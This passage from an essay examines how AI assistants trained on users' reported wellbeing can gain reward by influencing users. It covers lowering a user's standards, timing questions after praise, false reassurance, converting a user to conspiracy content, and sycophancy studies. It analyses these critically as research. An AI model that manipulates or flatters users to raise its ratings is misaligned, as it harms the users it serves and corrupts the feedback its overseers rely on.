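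The same could happen with Ana. As her standards fall, she might mention her old friend less often, and a model might learn to predict her answer from how often she does. Cutting the standards variable would then leave much of the effect in place. If more than 0.5 of the 1.2 remained, lowering her standards would again score highest. Carey and colleagues had already warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if another variable can stand in for the one the designer cut. This problem differs from a failure of independent fixability. Better data might separate Ana's standards from how often she mentions her friend, because she could stop mentioning the friend without lowering her standards. But no data could separate her evaluation from her wellbeing if they are the same thing.

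*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that avoids most of this estimation. The system optimizes only the immediate reward for each action, plus an overseer's judgment of how much that action improves future prospects. The assistant's actions in the first week would get no reward for raising Ana's answer in the sixth, so slowly lowering her standards would be rewarded only if the overseer approved of the individual steps. Praise just before the question could still be rewarded, because it works in a single step. The overseer would also need some idea of what makes Ana's future better, so this method doesn't avoid choosing a theory either.

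### Influence without an incentive

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system won't necessarily act on an incentive shown in a diagram, and that incentives depend on the whole training setup as well as on the objective. For example, an assistant might never discover that lowering people's standards raises the life satisfaction they report. For a path-specific objective, it matters more that a system can also change something it has no incentive to change.

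Farquhar and colleagues found this in a simulated article recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a point for each click, and users became a little more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop the drift in those preferences, and it didn't make the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

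Everitt, replying to Armstrong and Gorman, agreed that a system may influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing something else. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because a system that relies on a proxy can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Path-specific objectives are therefore safest for things that withstand ordinary influence. Farquhar and colleagues compare such things to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if someone uses it as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since many sides already try to persuade people. Ana's standards may be less stable, since few people campaign about whether she needs a close friend, and the assistant may be the only one that discusses her life with her every day.

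Suppose it is patient, funny and available at midnight. It has no incentive to lower her standards, but after a year of its company she may come to think she can do without close friends. If the developer assumes each month that her standards would otherwise stay as they are, every small decline becomes part of the next month's default, and the change would never show up in the score.

The developer could look for such drift by comparing Ana's standards with those of similar people who don't use the assistant. But penalizing the drift would bring back the problem that Ward and colleagues describe with impact penalties. If Ana decided on her own that she had been asking too much of life, the assistant would get a higher reward by talking her out of it.

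## Penalizing influence when the theory of wellbeing is disputed

Before training begins, Ana's developer has to decide which of her higher answers count as improvements, and philosophers won't have settled the question by then. But the theories of wellbeing agree about some of her cases. The table assumes that Ana's standing evaluation is the verdict that matters, that she has no particular wish for compliments, and that a desire counts only if the person actually gets what they want.

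| Case | Life satisfaction, unrestricted | Life satisfaction, informed and autonomous | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Question right after praise | Report-only | Report-only | Changes wellbeing, slightly | Report-only | Depends: is enjoyment on the list? |
| (b) "People like you say 8" | Report-only | Report-only | Report-only | Report-only | Report-only |
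| (c) Lower standards | Changes wellbeing | Depends: was the persuasion open or sly? | Depends: does she feel better? | Depends: do her desires change too? | Depends: is contentment on the list? |
| (d) False reassurance | Changes wellbeing | Report-only | Changes wellbeing | Report-only | Depends: how much does contentment count against truth? |
| (e) Repaired friendship | Changes wellbeing | Changes wellbeing | Changes wellbeing | Changes wellbeing | Changes wellbeing |

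Only case (b), the remark about other people's answers, is report-only in every column. A developer can therefore refuse to reward re-anchoring (changing what Ana takes the numbers to mean) without taking a side on which theory of wellbeing is correct. Detecting re-anchoring would still require calibration questions about lives.

Withholding credit for re-anchoring is better than punishing it, because some re-anchoring is useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to state preferences that fit the model a training algorithm assumes, and treats this as separate from the true reward function the algorithm is meant to learn. Similarly, Ana might think that a 10 means a life without any bad days. Correcting her would change her number and make it more accurate, but an assistant that lost reward whenever it changed how she used the scale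 would leave her confused.

Refusing credit for timing the question, as in case (a), is nearly as safe. For a hedonist, this ignores only a few minutes of pleasure. Only a theorist who thinks wellbeing consists in the occasion judgment has a serious objection.

The theories disagree about whether the false reassurance in case (d) made Ana better off, but the developer can forbid lying without settling that question. Case (c), in which the assistant lowers her standards, is harder. If the assistant does this openly and honestly, it breaks no rule that nearly everyone accepts. One theory counts the result as a benefit, and whether the others do depends on details that the developer may be unable to observe.

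### Evaluations that the system can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the computer scientists Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical model of a version of this dispute in which one person's evaluations conflict at different times. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world and a single fixed reward function scores the result. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. Ana can therefore score the same event differently in January and in June.

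Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores the content at −100 and wants the system never to show it, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Seeing the content turns him into one. He then scores it at 100 and wants the system always to show it, even if he were to lose interest.

Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob gives at that moment, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Showing him the content for n steps earns

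−100 + 100(n − 1)

This is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he starts out strongly opposed to becoming one.

Judging everything by Bob's initial evaluation avoids this if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him the content. If he lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time might not help, because a conspiracy theorist would repeat that he wants the content.

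Going by someone's initial evaluations can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet. He finds that he hates it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that went by his original ambition would keep encouraging him.

Ana's monthly report works like Bob's current score, since she answers by whatever standards she has that day. Using the standards she had when she installed the assistant would remove the reward for lowering them. But it would also hold her to those standards if she later changed them for good reasons of her own.

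Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so it isn't obvious that Bob's natural evaluation is the right one. The same numbers would fit a boy who loathes piano lessons and is later very glad that his parents insisted. The rewards therefore don't capture whatever makes the parents' influence better than the conspiracy content.

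### Eight objectives and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can change people's evaluations. Some of the names below are simplified.

| Objective | Whose evaluation scores each moment | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the influence |
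| Initial | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or misery like Derek's |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | No credit for helping people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, with influence on evaluations forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
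| Privileged | The one the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unanimous | Every evaluation the person could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as good as having no system | Often permits only inaction |

Each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The path-specific score from the previous section, which uses the standards Ana would have had under a default, is a natural-shifts objective. Ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final objective, because people rate a response after reading it. Such training therefore rewards a model for flattering them into a favorable rating.

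Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two possible evaluations and no way back from the second. They prove that a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will influence the person if their average score afterward would be higher than any policy could achieve without the influence. Shorter planning prevents slow influence campaigns but favors clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later.

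These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users, and they don't rule out a better ninth objective. The privileged objective differs from the others because Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with it if the designer picks an evaluation that leads to good behavior. They object that picking one means taking a stand on what is good for people, but a developer who adopts a theory of wellbeing is prepared to do that.

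Later work still requires that choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and concludes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. There is also more evidence that the problem arises in practice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied the intensity of a model's relationship-seeking behavior toward its users over 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on both that intensity and how much exposure people had.

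### Three policies

The simplest policy is to adopt one theory and tell users which. A hedonist developer would measure feelings, and a developer who accepts unrestricted life-satisfaction theory would not penalize influence that works by changing a user's standards. Ana would then know what the assistant gets credit for. But telling her doesn't make the theory true, and if one assistant has a million users, a mistake about wellbeing affects all of them.

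A developer who doesn't want to take sides could act only where the theories agree. One such rule withholds credit from an influence only if it does not benefit Ana under any of the theories. The rule withholds credit in case (b), and in case (a) if we ignore the brief pleasure of praise. In case (c), lowering her standards keeps its full credit, which in the previous section's example would be 1.2, compared with 0.5 for helping with the friendship. Although the rule is meant to be neutral, its effect in this case is the same as adopting unrestricted life-satisfaction theory.

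Another rule gives credit only if every theory agrees that Ana benefits. The repaired friendship then earns its 0.5, and lowering her standards earns nothing. This rule is safer, but it denies credit for some real benefits, whichever theory is true. If hedonism is true, for instance, the assistant should get credit for a pleasant evening that satisfies no important desire. Both rules rely on the same agreement among theories but treat disputed cases in opposite ways, so the developer can't use that agreement to choose between them.

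In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that governments face this problem whenever they try to improve wellbeing without saying what it is. An account that is neutral about what wellbeing is would have to concern wellbeing as a whole, give useful guidance, and avoid relying on any theory of wellbeing. Hersch argues that every existing attempt fails at least one of these requirements.

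Daniel Hausman treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them if they know their options, judge competently and are pursuing their own good. He uses platitudes about wellbeing to tell when these conditions hold. Hersch replies that similar platitudes support other measures, such as reported satisfaction, and provide no way to choose when the measures favor different policies. A developer might find that Ana opens the app every evening, reports an 8 and has lost touch with her friends. Her choices and report suggest that she is doing well, but the developer can't use the platitudes to decide whether to trust them.

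Haybron and Tiberius suggest that governments should go by people's personal welfare values, meaning what people value as part of their own wellbeing. Hersch replies that where every theory of wellbeing endorses those values, as with health, governments would get the same guidance from any of the theories. Where the theories disagree, people's values may be mistaken, and we can't tell whether they are without a standard of wellbeing. This seems right about Ana's lowered standards, since deferring to either her new values or her old ones assumes that the chosen values are a good enough guide to her wellbeing.

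Hersch's own proposal is a compromise that makes limited use of theories. Suppose one friend likes ball games, another likes games without physical contact, and a third likes team sports. They might all be content to watch volleyball. Hersch similarly takes one central requirement from each family of theories: wellbeing must involve the person's experience, the person must endorse that experience, and what they experience must really occur. For policy purposes, wellbeing then consists in "endorsed veridical experiences".

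This compromise handles several of Ana's cases well. The repaired friendship meets all three requirements, and the false reassurance fails because the book isn't accurate. Correcting the errors without her knowledge wouldn't count, which some desire theorists will dislike. Hersch accepts a similar result about a researcher who never learns that her work led to a cure.

Lowered standards are still a problem. Hersch says the requirement of real occurrence excludes adaptation, among other things. But suppose Ana now endorses ordinary days that she used to find lacking. Those days are real and she experiences them, so they seem to qualify. The developer would need a further rule about which endorsements count. Hersch doesn't claim that the compromise is the correct theory of wellbeing, and thinks no existing measure is clearly the best way to apply it.

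### Letting the user choose in advance

The third policy lets Ana choose the standard. When she installs the assistant, she could write that a good life for her includes a close friend and work to be proud of, and the developer could score later changes against that description. This wouldn't impose the developer's view of a good life on her, and it would remove the reward for talking her out of her own.

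However, people change their minds about such instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If the assistant follows the first instruction, it overrules her later request, but if it follows the second, it removes the protection she asked for. If Ana can revise her standards whenever she likes, an assistant that benefits from the revision has a reason to encourage it.

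The developer could reduce this incentive by rewarding the assistant only for improvements that come after each revision of Ana's standards. If her answer rises from 6 to 8 on the day she adopts lower standards, the assistant would get no reward for those two points. Ana could also revise her standards once a year on a form that the assistant never sees. Her standards could still drift because she enjoys the assistant's company, but these precautions would remove most of the assistant's reward for deliberately trying to lower them.

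A choice made in advance can also be a bad one. Hawkins's housewife might write that a good life for her is a life of obedience. An objective-list theorist would say that an assistant that followed her instructions was serving her badly, and Sumner would ask how she came to hold those values. A better defense of the policy is that people have a claim to decide what an assistant tries to do to them, whether or not they decide well. That is a reason to respect Ana's choice, but it isn't evidence that a higher score will mean she is better off.

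### A wellbeing mode for language models

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed an opt-in wellbeing mode that would give users some of this choice. Users could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

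Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing broadly, as how far an interaction supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, and decline to commit to a single philosophical doctrine. But the outcomes they suggest measuring fit some theories better than others:

- Satisfaction with Life Scale: This asks people to judge their lives as a whole, so it suits life-satisfaction theory. Lowering Ana's standards would probably raise her score.
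- Progress toward goals: This suits a desire theory. An assistant could improve it by suggesting easier goals.
- Reduced regret: This gives authority to the person's later view, like the final objective. An assistant could help Ana choose better, or persuade her afterward that she had chosen well.
- PERMA Profiler: This questionnaire covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which looks like an objective list. But people rate themselves, so Ana might report more accomplishment because she wrongly believes that her book is accurate.
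- More accurate beliefs: This suits an objective list that includes knowledge, or Sumner's information condition. It is the only one of these measures that the false reassurance would clearly make worse.

Using several measures makes it harder to improve the overall score by manipulating one of them. But the developer has to weight them, and the weights determine how much extra contentment would make up for a false belief or a lost friend. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the weights should vary with the context and the role the user has chosen. They also acknowledge that methods for estimating how much each reply contributed to a distant outcome don't specify which outcome to aim for.

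They have a good reply to the complaint that long-term measurement is noisy and intrusive. Companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which may also shape people's lives, and nobody audits the results. Even a questionable mix of wellbeing measures could be better. They want companies to disclose whether each mode aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. This isn't specific enough for Ana, because she can't tell from "longer-term outcomes" whether the assistant gets credit when she comes to expect less.

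### What the user studies measured

Anderson and colleagues support their case partly with a UK AI Security Institute trial of AI advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of an advice conversation about health, careers or relationships, or to a control conversation about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

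By then, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure within the advice group from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice did not improve wellbeing more than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group had gained 0.09 less on a combined wellbeing score (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 and was consistent with zero.

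This is decent evidence against a lasting advantage for one session of advice, but not against a benefit from months of good coaching. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how the advice group would have done with no conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared three five-minute chatbot conversations with writing a journal, and found that the conversations had a positive immediate effect on wellbeing.

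The combined score in the UK trial also relies on assumptions about wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues derived it statistically from ten self-report measures, which covered mood, anxiety, depression, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, feelings about work and general wellbeing. One kind of change could therefore offset another. A hedonist would want to look at the feelings separately, while a desire theorist would ask whether the advice helped people get the job or relationship they wanted.

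At the follow-up, people who said they had followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than those who hadn't, and the difference was 0.17 in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues warn that some people may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it, which would make the study itself a report-only influence on their answers.

Anderson and colleagues also cite evidence of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users excessively. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares models with humans on five behaviors that protect a user's self-image or avoid challenging them. It finds that datasets of human preferences, which developers use in training, implicitly reward such behavior. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants in total, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice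 on Reddit. They also rated it as warmer and more effective. These judgments don't show what happened to anyone who took the advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic AI affects users. They first found that 11 models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

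After eight turns of conversation, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis from an earlier version of the paper (2025), the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

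Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not wellbeing. An objective-list theorist who values friendship already has reason to worry about the result, but a hedonist would want to know whether people felt worse later. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, since no one outside the conversation had judged those conflicts. Users also don't accept everything a model tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalized models, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted poorly justified moral advice.

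But participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. Training an assistant on those ratings would do little to encourage it to help Ana write to her old friend, and could encourage it to tell her that the quarrel wasn't her fault.
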